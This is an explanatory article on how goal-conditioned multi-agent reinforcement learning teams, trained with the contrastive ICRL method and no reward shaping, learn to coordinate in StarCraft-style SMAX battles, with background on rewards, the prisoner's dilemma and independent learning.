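# Cooperation among goal-conditioned agents trained without reward shaping

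## Goals, rewards and groups of learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent's environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment. For example, each agent might control one unit of an army in a computer game or one leg of a walking robot.

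Designers usually write the reward by hand. A reward that comes only at the end of a long task is hard to learn from, so they often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. A goal-conditioned agent instead takes as input an outcome chosen by the designer and tries to bring it about, with no extra reward along the way. Groups of agents trained this way have learned to coordinate. Whether this counts as learning to cooperate depends on the definition of cooperation.

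### Policies, observations and values

The state is a full description of the environment at one moment. An agent often sees only part of it, called its observation. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action for each observation.

Learning algorithms evaluate a policy by its return, which is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from a state and a particular first action, so an agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy can pick the action with the highest Q-value. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and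 colleagues, 2023) defines these terms for one agent and then for many.

### One battle, three rewards

In a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, five marines, each controlled by a learning agent, face six marines that follow a fixed script. The five win if they kill all six.

A dense reward pays out at many steps along the way. In the version that *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, an agent earns the health and shield points it removes from an enemy at each step, 10 points for a kill, and on victory each surviving agent gets 200 points divided by the size of the team. (A final rescaling caps the group's total at 20.)

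This reward is also shaped, because agents earn it for damage and kills when the aim is to win. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the benchmark these battles come from, uses a similarly shaped reward by default, although its stated goal is the highest possible win rate. Dense and shaped rewards usually go together, but density describes when agents receive a reward, while shaping describes what they receive it for. In the 2024 experiment, agents receive the total of all damage and kill points only when the battle ends, so the reward is still shaped but no longer dense. Conversely, an agent that gets a point for every apple it eats, in a game about eating apples, has a dense reward with no shaping.

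A sparse reward gives agents credit only for completing the task. The StarCraft benchmark has an optional sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

If a team kills four of the six marines and is then wiped out, the dense reward gives it 40 points for the kills, before rescaling, and more for the damage. The 0/1 reward gives it nothing, the same as a team that died without fighting. The dense reward therefore gives a beginner something to improve on, but it also builds in the designer's opinion that dealing damage is the way to win. Nimonkar and colleagues object to dense rewards because such built-in opinions can limit agents to solutions people already know.

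### A goal is still an objective

Nimonkar and colleagues describe the same kind of battle with a goal, which is for the enemies' total health to be 0. A function called the goal mapping computes this total from the agents' joint observations. They use a mapping because a goal is usually a property that many states share. For example, a basketball can go through the hoop with the players standing almost anywhere. Each agent's policy is $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given the agent's own observation $o$ and the goal $g$.

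What does it mean to pursue a goal well? The usual measure is discounted occupancy, the share of time spent at the goal, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, p(s_t = g)$$

Here $p(s_t = g)$ is the probability that the goal holds at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1 when there are finitely many states. If a clock has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, the occupancy for $\gamma = 0.99$ is the probability that the team is at the goal when the clock stops.

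If a team reaches the goal at step $t$ and stays there, every term of the sum before $t$ is zero and the rest add up to $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Nimonkar and colleagues used, a team that arrives at step 50 scores $0.99^{50} = 0.605$, and one that arrives at step 100 scores $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. The score depends on reliability as well as speed. A team that arrives at step 50 in 60% of its attempts, and never in the others, scores 0.363 on average, almost the same as one that always arrives at step 100.

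Staying at the goal greatly affects the score in this calculation. A team that reaches the goal at step 50 and leaves immediately scores 0.006. This hardly matters in a battle, since dead enemies stay dead. *GCHR* (2025) assumes that any goal, once reached, stays reached, because this simplifies the analysis. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, treat every episode as endless and note that a finite episode can be made endless by adding a state that the agent never leaves.

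Now compare this with an ordinary reward of 1 at every step where the goal holds and 0 at every other step. The expected reward at step $t$ is just the probability of being at the goal then, $p(s_t = g)$. The expected return is the discounted sum of those probabilities, which is the occupancy divided by $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that means multiplying every score by 100: the team that arrives at step 50 has a return of 60.5 where before it had an occupancy of 0.605. Multiplying all scores by the same number cannot change which policy is best, so the two objectives are equivalent. (Nimonkar and colleagues leave the constant out when they equate the two, which does no harm.)

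In a continuous space, a robot's chance of standing on an exact point is zero, so the 0/1 reward would always be 0. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces this reward with the probability density of reaching the goal at the next step, and the equivalence still holds.

Agents trained without reward shaping therefore still have an objective. Liu and colleagues stress that their agent never receives a reward, not even a sparse one, and that is true of the signals their algorithm learns from. But training still pushes the policy towards a specific goal that somebody chose, and that choice affects which outcomes are valued. If the goal is zero enemy health, a victory with one survivor is worth as much as an equally fast victory with five.

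### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

Tasks with several agents also differ in how the agents' objectives relate. In a common-interest task, all agents gain from the same outcomes. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that cooperation is impossible only under pure conflict.

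Du and colleagues use football to illustrate the differences between common interest, mixed motives and social dilemmas. Players who care only about winning have a common interest, and any of them will pass to a teammate with a better shot. If each player also gets a bonus for every goal they score, the game has mixed motives, because a player may now prefer to shoot. If the opposing manager secretly offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player's private interest directly conflicts with the team's. This last case is a social dilemma, a situation in which individually sensible choices produce a bad result for the group.

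Two agents given the same instruction can still have conflicting interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes symmetric objectives, as when two agents each want a prize only one can win, from identical objectives, as when two teammates win the prize together or not at all. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that the goal in a foraging task could be to collect ten trees, or to collect more trees than another player. Two agents that each pursue the second goal are rivals, even though neither has received a shaped reward.

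### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or confess. Game theorists call silence cooperation (with the other suspect) and confession defection. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, give the conventional payoffs, in points, where more is better:

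| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its co-player's. A player receives the temptation payoff T = 5 for defecting alone, the reward R = 3 for joint cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for joint defection, and the "sucker's" payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. The game is a dilemma because T > R > P > S.

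If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own, so it is stable but can still be bad for every agent. Joint defection is an equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that it is the only one in a single round.

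When the game is repeated, players can respond to each other's earlier moves. If the game has no fixed last round and the players care enough about the future, cooperating until the other player defects, and always defecting after that, is also an equilibrium strategy. Cooperation and defection can then both be stable, and the strategies that agents learn may depend on their initial strategies.

### Learning while others learn

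The simplest way to train a group is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A central controller could instead pick every agent's action, but the number of joint actions quickly becomes unmanageable as agents are added. In the StarCraft benchmark, where each unit has at least seven possible actions, five units have at least 16,807 joint actions.

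Independent learning uses single-agent algorithms, which assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. This assumption holds if the other agents have stopped learning, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the problem then reduces to an ordinary single-agent one. Usually, though, the other agents are still learning, and each time one updates its policy, the same action in the same state starts to have different consequences. This is called non-stationarity.

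With the payoffs in the table, an agent that always cooperates averages 2.7 points a round when its co-player cooperates 90% of the time. If the co-player then learns to defect and cooperates only 10% of the time, the agent's average drops to 0.3, even though the agent's behavior and the rules of the game haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this instability in general terms and adds that it voids the usual mathematical guarantees that single-agent learning will converge. Experience gathered early in training also becomes outdated, because it records how teammates used to behave.

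People still use the method, partly because it can work well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it often works surprisingly well when the agents are alike, share one set of network parameters and receive dense rewards. Goal-conditioned teams usually meet the first two conditions but by design lack dense rewards, which is part of what makes their results interesting. Du and colleagues cite work by Leibo and others suggesting that the moving target can even help, because a growing population keeps pushing agents out of mediocre strategies they would otherwise settle into.

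In the prisoner's dilemma, though, independent learners tend to defect, as the payoffs encourage. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) describes earlier experiments with the repeated game in which two learners, each ignoring that the other was also learning, ended up always defecting.

### Two things called cooperation

Researchers use "cooperation" to mean two things. One is coordination, in which agents that all want the same outcome fit their actions together. The other is restraint, in which an agent does not defect even though it would do better by defecting.

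Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In simulated traffic together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

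Restraint is a separate matter, and a shared reward can remove the need for it. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both scores, joint cooperation gives each player 6, one-sided defection 5 and joint defection 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so even a completely selfish learner would cooperate. Its cooperation would not show how it would behave under the original payoffs.

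Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, made essentially this comparison on a larger scale. They trained independent learners with the same algorithm in a set of social dilemmas, once with individual rewards and once with a common reward shared by all agents. In Coins, where picking up the other player's coins hurts that player, the mean return was 39 with individual rewards and 164 with the common reward. In an open orchard where apples regrow only if the agents leave some unpicked, the mean returns were 67 and 420. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, they were 0 and 970.

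An agent rewarded for every apple the group collects gives up nothing by going to clean the river, so the return of 970 is not evidence of restraint. Better coordination is also possible, since the return in Clean Up rose to 1,780 when Guo and colleagues had agents count each other's rewards at half the weight of their own. Their explanation is that under a fully common reward, an agent struggles to tell which of its own actions helped and can benefit from others' work without contributing.

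The units in a StarCraft team with one shared goal are in the same position as the agents with the common reward. Every unit has the goal of reducing enemy health to zero, and none can gain at a teammate's expense. A high win rate is good evidence that the units have learned to coordinate, but it cannot be evidence that they would still cooperate if they could gain by defecting.

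## How a team is trained on one shared goal

Nimonkar and colleagues train such a team with independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL). This method builds on contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), in which a single agent learns which actions lead to which later states by distinguishing real future states from randomly drawn ones. In ICRL, each agent learns this way from its own observations and actions, but the future states are outcomes of the whole team.

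### One round of training

ICRL trains three neural networks. One is the policy, and the other two together form the critic, a function that scores how well an action serves a goal. Training repeats the following round for a total of 50 million steps in the environment:

1. Give every agent the same goal. In the StarCraft battles this is always a total enemy health of 0.
2. Let the team play, with each agent choosing its actions from its own observation and the goal.
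3. Store everyone's observations and actions in a replay buffer, a memory of recent episodes.
4. Draw a batch of moments from the buffer and label each one with an outcome that the team really reached later in the same episode.
5. Update the critic so that it can tell these real outcomes from random ones.
6. Update the policy so that it prefers actions with high scores from the critic.

In the walking-robot tasks, the goal is a position that the program draws at random from a disc with a radius of 10 metres. The rest of the round is the same. No step uses a reward, not even the 0/1 reward.

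### Learning from failed episodes

An untrained team almost never wins a battle, but the relabelling in step 4 lets it learn from its defeats. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from the miss.

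"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests relabelling on a puzzle in which an agent must turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 at every step until the strings match. A standard algorithm could solve the puzzle only up to 13 bits, where there are 8,192 possible strings. With relabelling, the same algorithm easily solved it up to 50 bits, where there are about $10^{15}$.

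If a StarCraft team faces enemies with a total health of 500 and dies when 320 is left, it has failed to reach 0, but it has still produced an example of how to reach 320, and of how to reach 410 on the way there. As the team improves, the outcomes in its buffer move closer to 0, so the training goals get harder without anyone scheduling them. This is why Andrychowicz and colleagues call their method a form of implicit curriculum.

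Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions an agent picks but not what those actions do. For example, a shot removes the same amount of health whatever the team's goal was. The method also needs a function that maps a state to the goal it achieves. In ICRL, this function is the goal mapping. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists the need for such a function as one of two assumptions, the other being that each goal comes with a yes-or-no reward.

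Relabelling is more complicated for teams because an agent's teammates also act on the goal. If everyone had received the goal of 320 instead of 0, the teammates might have fought differently. A relabelled example therefore shows how to reach 320 alongside teammates who are aiming for 0. This is less of a problem because 0 is the goal the designers care about, and every teammate was pursuing it in the stored battles.

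To choose which later outcome to use as the label, ICRL draws a random delay $k$ from a geometric distribution, $P(k) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and takes the team's outcome $k$ steps later. Outcomes therefore appear in the training data in proportion to their discounted occupancy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay has a 1% chance of ending at each step and averages 100 steps. A battle may last only 50 to 100 steps, so the delay has to be limited to the steps left in the episode.

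### How the critic scores an action

The critic's score for an observation $o$, an action $a$ and a goal $g$ is

$$f(o,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(o,a) - \psi(g) \rVert_2$$

The encoder $\phi$ is a network that maps one agent's observation and action to a point in a high-dimensional space, and the encoder $\psi$ maps a goal to a point in the same space. The score is the negative straight-line distance between the two points, so closer points score higher, up to a maximum of 0. After training, an action should lie near the outcomes it tends to lead to.

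To train the encoders, ICRL takes a batch of $K$ examples, usually 256. Each example joins one agent's observation and action, $(o_i, a_i)$, to the outcome $g_i$ that the whole team later reached. The outcomes of the other examples serve as wrong answers, and the critic has to pick out the right one. The loss, a symmetric version of a standard loss called InfoNCE, is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{f(o_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_i,a_i,g_j)}} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{f(o_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_j,a_j,g_i)}}$$

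Take a batch of three examples. In the first, a unit shoots at the nearest enemy, and its team later gets total enemy health down to 320. The outcomes of the other two examples are 410 and 500. Suppose the encoders currently place the unit's observation and action at distances 1, 2 and 3 from these outcomes:

| Outcome | Distance $d$ | $e^{-d}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 (the true one) | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
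| 410 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The middle column adds up to 0.553, and dividing each entry by that total gives the probabilities. The critic gives the true outcome a probability of 0.665, so this row adds $-\ln 0.665 \approx 0.41$ to the loss. A critic that gave each outcome a probability of one third would add 1.10. The update then pulls the true outcome closer and pushes the other two away. It pushes the outcome at distance 2 almost three times as hard as the one at distance 3, because the critic gave the nearer one a higher probability.

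The second sum in the loss measures how well the critic identifies which of the three observation-action pairs led to a given outcome, such as 320. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the row's probabilities unchanged, so the first sum is unaffected if the critic rates one action too highly for every outcome. This error would mislead the policy, which works by comparing actions. The second sum penalizes the error because it compares actions for a fixed outcome.

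The full loss also has a small penalty on the logarithms of the denominators, which discourages high scores across the board. (Nimonkar and colleagues weight it at 0.01 in their equation and at 0.1 in their list of settings.)

An implementation needs the minus sign in $f$. The text of the ICRL paper includes it, but the pseudocode defines $f$ as the plain distance. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, who wrote the codebase that ICRL extends, also omit it from their formula in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (2024). Without the minus sign, the true outcome in the table would have a probability of 0.09, and training would drive matching points apart. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same codebase and includes the minus sign in the score, though its loss keeps only the second of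 the two sums.

### What the scores mean

The critic only ever practises telling outcomes apart, yet its scores end up standing in for a Q-function. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* proves this for a close relative of the loss above. For the best possible critic,

$$e^{f(o,a,g)} = \frac{p(g \mid o,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g \mid o,a)$ is the discounted occupancy of the goal after that observation and action, and $p(g)$ is how common the goal is in the data overall. ICRL's critic has the same property up to a constant factor.

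Suppose the enemies' total health is 100 in 3% of all outcomes in the buffer, 6% of those that follow shooting, and 1.5% of those that follow running away. Dividing the last two figures by the overall frequency $p(g)$, which is 3%, gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, so shooting rates four times as high as running away for reaching 100. Dividing 6% by 1.5% gives the same result. Because $p(g)$ is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the policy's choice.

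These probabilities describe what happened in the stored episodes, under the policies the agents had at the time, rather than what a team would achieve if it played perfectly from then on. ICRL relies on repetition to close that gap. A slightly better policy produces better episodes, which train a better critic. The 2022 proof that single-agent CRL converges requires an extra step that discards some training examples, and ICRL's published algorithm doesn't include it. The evidence that this loop works for teams is experimental.

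### From scores to actions

The policy update is simple by comparison. The algorithm draws observations and achieved outcomes from the buffer, lets the policy choose an action for each, and adjusts the policy to raise the average score:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,g),\; a \sim \pi(a \mid o,g)}\left[ f(o,a,g) \right]$$

The goals in this formula are the relabelled ones, so a team that has never won trains to reach 410 or 320. In its next battle, the goal is set to 0, and the team has no examples of reaching 0 to learn from. Its behaviour then depends on how the networks generalise from the outcomes they were trained on, and explanations of its exploration also start from this generalisation.

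Relabelling alone doesn't achieve this. Nimonkar and colleagues compared ICRL with four other ways of learning from the same kind of relabelled data. The task was 2s3z, a StarCraft battle fought by two stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three zealots, which fight at close range. These are the average win rates over five training runs:

| Learning method | After 4 million steps | After 8 million steps |
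|---|---|---|
| ICRL | 18% | 82% |
| ICRL with one network as critic in place of two encoders | 5% | 31% |
| A one-network critic that learns partly from its own earlier estimates | 1% | 16% |
| Imitation of the actions that led to each outcome | 33% | 38% |
| Hindsight experience replay | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the most informative, since that method differs from ICRL only in the critic's architecture. Nimonkar and colleagues conclude that separate encoders help the critic apply what it learns from one relabelled episode to another. That seems plausible, although the evidence is one task and five runs. Imitation was ahead at 4 million steps and then barely improved, possibly because it copies whatever the team happened to do on the way to an outcome, while ICRL looks for the action that makes the outcome most likely.

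### Credit for a shared outcome

ICRL has no dedicated mechanism for credit assignment, the problem of deciding which units deserve credit for a team's win. At every step of a stored battle, each of the five units supplies its own observation and action, which are labeled with a later outcome of the whole team. A unit that hid in a corner throughout a victory therefore contributes examples in which hiding led to an enemy health of 0.

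Averaging over many battles evens out the luck of having good or bad teammates. Suppose that a team wins 30% of the time when a unit in a certain position attacks, and 10% of the time when it hides. Some units that hide will win because of their teammates, but attacking still gets the higher score on average. Each unit's critic in effect estimates the team's chance of success given that unit's action, averaged over whatever the others might do.

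This works cleanly if all the battles come from a single version of the policy, but the buffer mixes versions. If later versions attack more often and also have better teammates, attacking will look better than it is, because it tends to occur alongside good teammates. The buffer holds only fairly recent data, which should limit the distortion.

Averaging over teammates' actions can also hide a good joint plan. Suppose two units always win if both attack, always lose if only one does, and win 40% of the time if both hold back. If each unit currently attacks 20% of the time, a unit that attacks wins 20% of the time, and a unit that holds back wins 32% of the time ($0.8 \times 40\%$). Both units therefore learn to hold back, although attacking together would always win. Attacking is the better choice only if the teammate attacks more than about 29% of the time.

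Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, call this trap relative overgeneralisation. They found that their independent learners could in principle fall into it, but saw no sign of it in the StarCraft battles they tested. They suggest this is because a battle unfolds over many steps, so units can break one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

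### One policy for every agent

All the agents in an ICRL team use the same policy network and the same two encoders. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this approach, called parameter sharing, back to work by Tan in 1993. It lets the team learn more from the same amount of data, because every agent can immediately use what is learned from one agent's experience. A five-agent team gets five examples from every step of a battle.

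Agents that share a policy can still behave differently, because they see different things and the network can respond differently to each. But sharing does require that an agent can tell what kind of agent it is. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) describes a simple task in which each agent should move towards a particular colour but cannot perceive its own. Agents with separate networks learned the task easily, while a single shared policy learned a poor compromise. In another task, where rewards were very sparse, separate networks seemed to learn nothing useful, and sharing helped by pooling the few rewards that the agents found. Nimonkar and colleagues handle mixed teams by including each agent's index or type in its observation.

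Each agent acts on the goal and its own current observation. It has no memory of earlier observations because the experiments used no recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. During training, however, the outcome labels depend on the whole team's observations, so ICRL is not strictly independent learning, as Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge. They add that labels based on one agent's own observations can replace the team-level ones without much loss.

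ICRL takes this layout from independent PPO (IPPO), which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested. IPPO also shares its networks, trains on the team's reward and gives each agent a critic that uses only local observations. A centralised critic instead uses the full state of the game during training. IPPO did better than MAPPO, a similar algorithm with a centralised critic, on three hard maps. On the map called corridor, IPPO had a median win rate of 80%, against a reported 0% for MAPPO. On the other two, the figures were 60% against 9% and 90% against 80%.

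That result weakly supports ICRL's use of local critics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO's success depended on clipping, a rule that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Without clipping, it did badly on all six maps they tried. ICRL is instead built on soft actor-critic, a single-agent algorithm. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) rename it "ICSAC" for that reason in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, and their own variant adds the contrastive critic to PPO.

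### Choosing between separate actions

The policy update depends on how the critic's score would change if the action changed slightly. A robot's joint allows such small changes because its motor can push a little harder, but a StarCraft unit has to choose between separate actions, such as moving left or shooting, with nothing in between.

Suppose the policy network outputs the numbers 2, 1 and 0 for three actions. The arithmetic from the table turns them into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The critic usually receives the chosen action as a "hard" vector, (1, 0, 0). If the first output rises from 2 to 2.1, the hard vector stays the same, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the outputs. A common workaround, the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax trick, gives the critic the hard vector but calculates the update as though the action had been the "soft" vector of probabilities,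 so the update is only approximate.

Nimonkar and colleagues give the critic the soft vector both when they train the critic and when they update the policy. A rise from 2 to 2.1 now changes the critic's input to about (0.687, 0.229, 0.084), and the algorithm can compute the exact effect on the score. When they used hard vectors instead on 2s3z, the team did not win once during training. They suspect that approximate updates do the most harm early in training, when the team depends on the critic to find anything useful. They report the comparison for only this task, so it's unclear how often the method would fail without soft actions.

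The soft vector also has a drawback. It can assign 66.5% to shooting, but a unit in the game either shoots or doesn't. Osman and colleagues argue that treating discrete actions as continuous introduces a bias and probably weakens ICRL. Their variant avoids this problem by averaging the critic's scores over all the available actions.

### What the designers supply

The designers give the agents one goal, one policy and a training signal about the team as a whole, so the agents don't have to discover that they are on the same side. The designers also choose the goal mapping, include unit types in the observations and, in StarCraft, list the actions possible at each moment.

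Other methods for sparse rewards give agents more guidance than ICRL does. MASER picks subgoals for individual agents from past experience, CMAE searches for rarely visited states and sends the team there, and LAIES adds a reward for actions with meaningful effects, which a designer has to define for each task. ICRL has no subgoals and no bonus for visiting new states, though it may still get some help with exploration. Its settings include a learning rate for "alpha", which in soft actor-critic is the weight on a term that favours randomness in choosing actions. Nimonkar and colleagues leave that term out of their equation for the policy, but the codebase they build on normally includes it. Such a term encourages varied actions but contains no information about which states are worth reaching.

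The agents also cannot send each other messages. Each agent can adjust to its teammates only by seeing what they do and by sharing a policy with them, which means they would respond to its situation as it does.

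## What teams learned when given only a goal

Nimonkar and colleagues tested ICRL on StarCraft-like battles, a game of tag, and walking robots whose limbs are separate agents. In all of these tasks the agents have common interests, so the results concern only coordination.

### Battles with a win-only reward

The battles take place in SMAX, a reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark built for fast simulation. Nimonkar and colleagues trained teams against a scripted enemy and compared ICRL with IPPO and MAPPO, which learned from the 0/1 reward for winning. None of the three methods used recurrent networks, and all received the list of possible actions.

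The table gives the highest average win rate that each method reached at any point in training, with the standard deviation across five runs.

| Map | Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 marines against 3 marines | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 8m | 8 marines against 8 marines | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
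| 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reporting the maximum win rate overstates the performance of any method whose win rate fluctuates during training. But it makes the zeros more convincing, because a maximum of zero means a method had no measurable success at any stage.

The gaps between ICRL and MAPPO are large, though each method had only five runs per map. If the two were equally good on a map, the chance of all five ICRL runs beating all five MAPPO runs would be 1 in 252.

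MAPPO's runs on 3m were close to all-or-nothing, with an average win rate of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.49. For example, two runs that reached 90% and three that never won would give these figures. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that luck made the difference. With only three marines on each side, a nearly random team may win now and then, and MAPPO can then build on that win.

They also estimated the probability that ICRL does better than MAPPO on a randomly chosen SMAX task. The tasks include some randomised battles where MAPPO did much better. The probability is 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.99) using maximum win rates, and 0.86 (0.73 to 0.95) using win rates at the end of training. Using the maxima favours ICRL slightly, but it is ahead on both measures. Against IPPO, the probability is 1.0 on both measures.

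The three methods share a definition of success, and Nimonkar and colleagues describe them as having access to the same sparse signal. But ICRL learns more from a defeat, because relabelling lets it use the enemy health that remains. This extra information can't fully explain ICRL's advantage, since hindsight experience replay used the same health totals on 2s3z and never won. ICRL also learned that map when the goal was a full observation instead of the health total.

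### Rivals without their usual rewards

A more serious objection is that IPPO and MAPPO normally learn from dense rewards. Osman and colleagues report that in SMAX's default setting, half of an agent's return comes from damage dealt and avoided during the battle, and the other half from winning. Nimonkar and colleagues removed the reward for damage. IPPO had done well on hard StarCraft maps when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested it, so its zeros here are weak evidence about its general quality, but they show that it can fail completely when it gets no reward until its first win.

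Nimonkar and colleagues reply that a 0/1 reward is the natural choice for a task with a clear end, because it requires knowing only what counts as success. They add that the CMAE and LAIES papers also used such a reward and reported similarly poor results for the methods they compared. Their more useful reply is a further comparison they ran with a method designed for sparse rewards.

That method comes from *MASER* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2022). For each agent, MASER searches a stored episode for the observation with the highest estimated value, which combines the agent's own Q-value with the whole team's. That observation becomes the agent's subgoal, and the agent earns an extra reward for getting close to it. On 2s3z with the win-only reward, MASER's win rate peaked at 0.01 ± 0.02, compared with 0.95 for ICRL.

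This may be because MASER picks subgoals using value estimates that depend on the rewards the team has received. Before the first win, every reward is zero, so the estimates can't show which observations are more useful for winning, and the subgoals are close to arbitrary. In the original MASER experiments, the agents also got bonuses for individual enemies and penalties when allies lost health. To match ICRL, Nimonkar and colleagues also ran MASER without the recurrent networks that Jeon and colleagues had included to help agents cope with seeing only part of the battlefield. MASER therefore ran without memory and without most of its original rewards.

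*LAGMA* (Na and Moon, 2024) takes a related approach that depends even more on early success. It sorts game states into a limited set of typical situations and estimates the value of each from the returns that followed it. It stores the most valuable sequences of situations and gives agents a bonus for following one of them. A sequence counts as goal-reaching only if the team earned the highest possible return, which in a battle means winning. Under a win-only reward, every sequence has a value of zero until the team first wins, so the ranking is meaningless. LAGMA scored zero in this setting.

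ICRL can learn long battles without subgoals, while two subgoal methods could not learn under the same conditions. Subgoals might still be useful, because both methods rank them by reward, and a method that ranked them differently might have done better.

ICRL's learning speed varied between experiments on the 2s3z map. After 5 million steps, it won 60% of its battles in the comparison with MASER, but only 33% in the comparison of learning methods.

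### An outside rerun

Osman and colleagues later ran ICRL as a baseline for their method. They used the recommended settings, and their results were consistent with the code released by Nimonkar and colleagues. Their six SMAX tasks were 3m, 8m and 6h_vs_8z from the table, a battle of five marines against six, and two randomised battles. They trained each method ten times on each task, for 80 million steps, and used 2,048 episodes for each measurement of the win rate.

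ICRL's combined score on the six tasks was 0.840 (95% confidence interval 0.824 to 0.859), while Osman and colleagues' PPO-based variant scored 0.956. Because Osman and colleagues wanted to show that their own method was better, they had no reason to make ICRL look good, so its score is fairly strong confirmation that ICRL works.

Osman and colleagues calculated the combined score by rescaling the results and averaging the middle half of them, so it is not a win rate. In Connector, a puzzle, each agent has to draw a path from its start to its target without crossing anyone else's. The PPO-based variant's combined score over four board sizes was 0.955, but it won only 10.7% of its episodes on the largest board, which had 23 agents. ICRL scored 0.909 on Connector. In JaxNav, where robots steer through a cluttered map to separate destinations, ICRL scored 0.626 and the variant scored 0.692.

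These two tasks extend the evidence beyond fighting, but they also change the goal. In Connector, each agent's default goal is to get closer to its own target, but the team wins only if every agent connects. An agent could block a teammate by the route it takes to its target, a problem that has no counterpart in the battles.

### Randomised battles

In the original StarCraft maps, the same units start in the same places every time. *SMACv2* (2022) tests how much a team can achieve by memorising what to do. In that experiment, agents saw only their own identity number and the current time step, so they could learn a routine such as "walk left for ten steps, then attack the second enemy" but could not react to anything. These policies did well on many maps. They failed to learn anything good on only four, and only one of those, 6h_vs_8z, is among the five maps in the table above.

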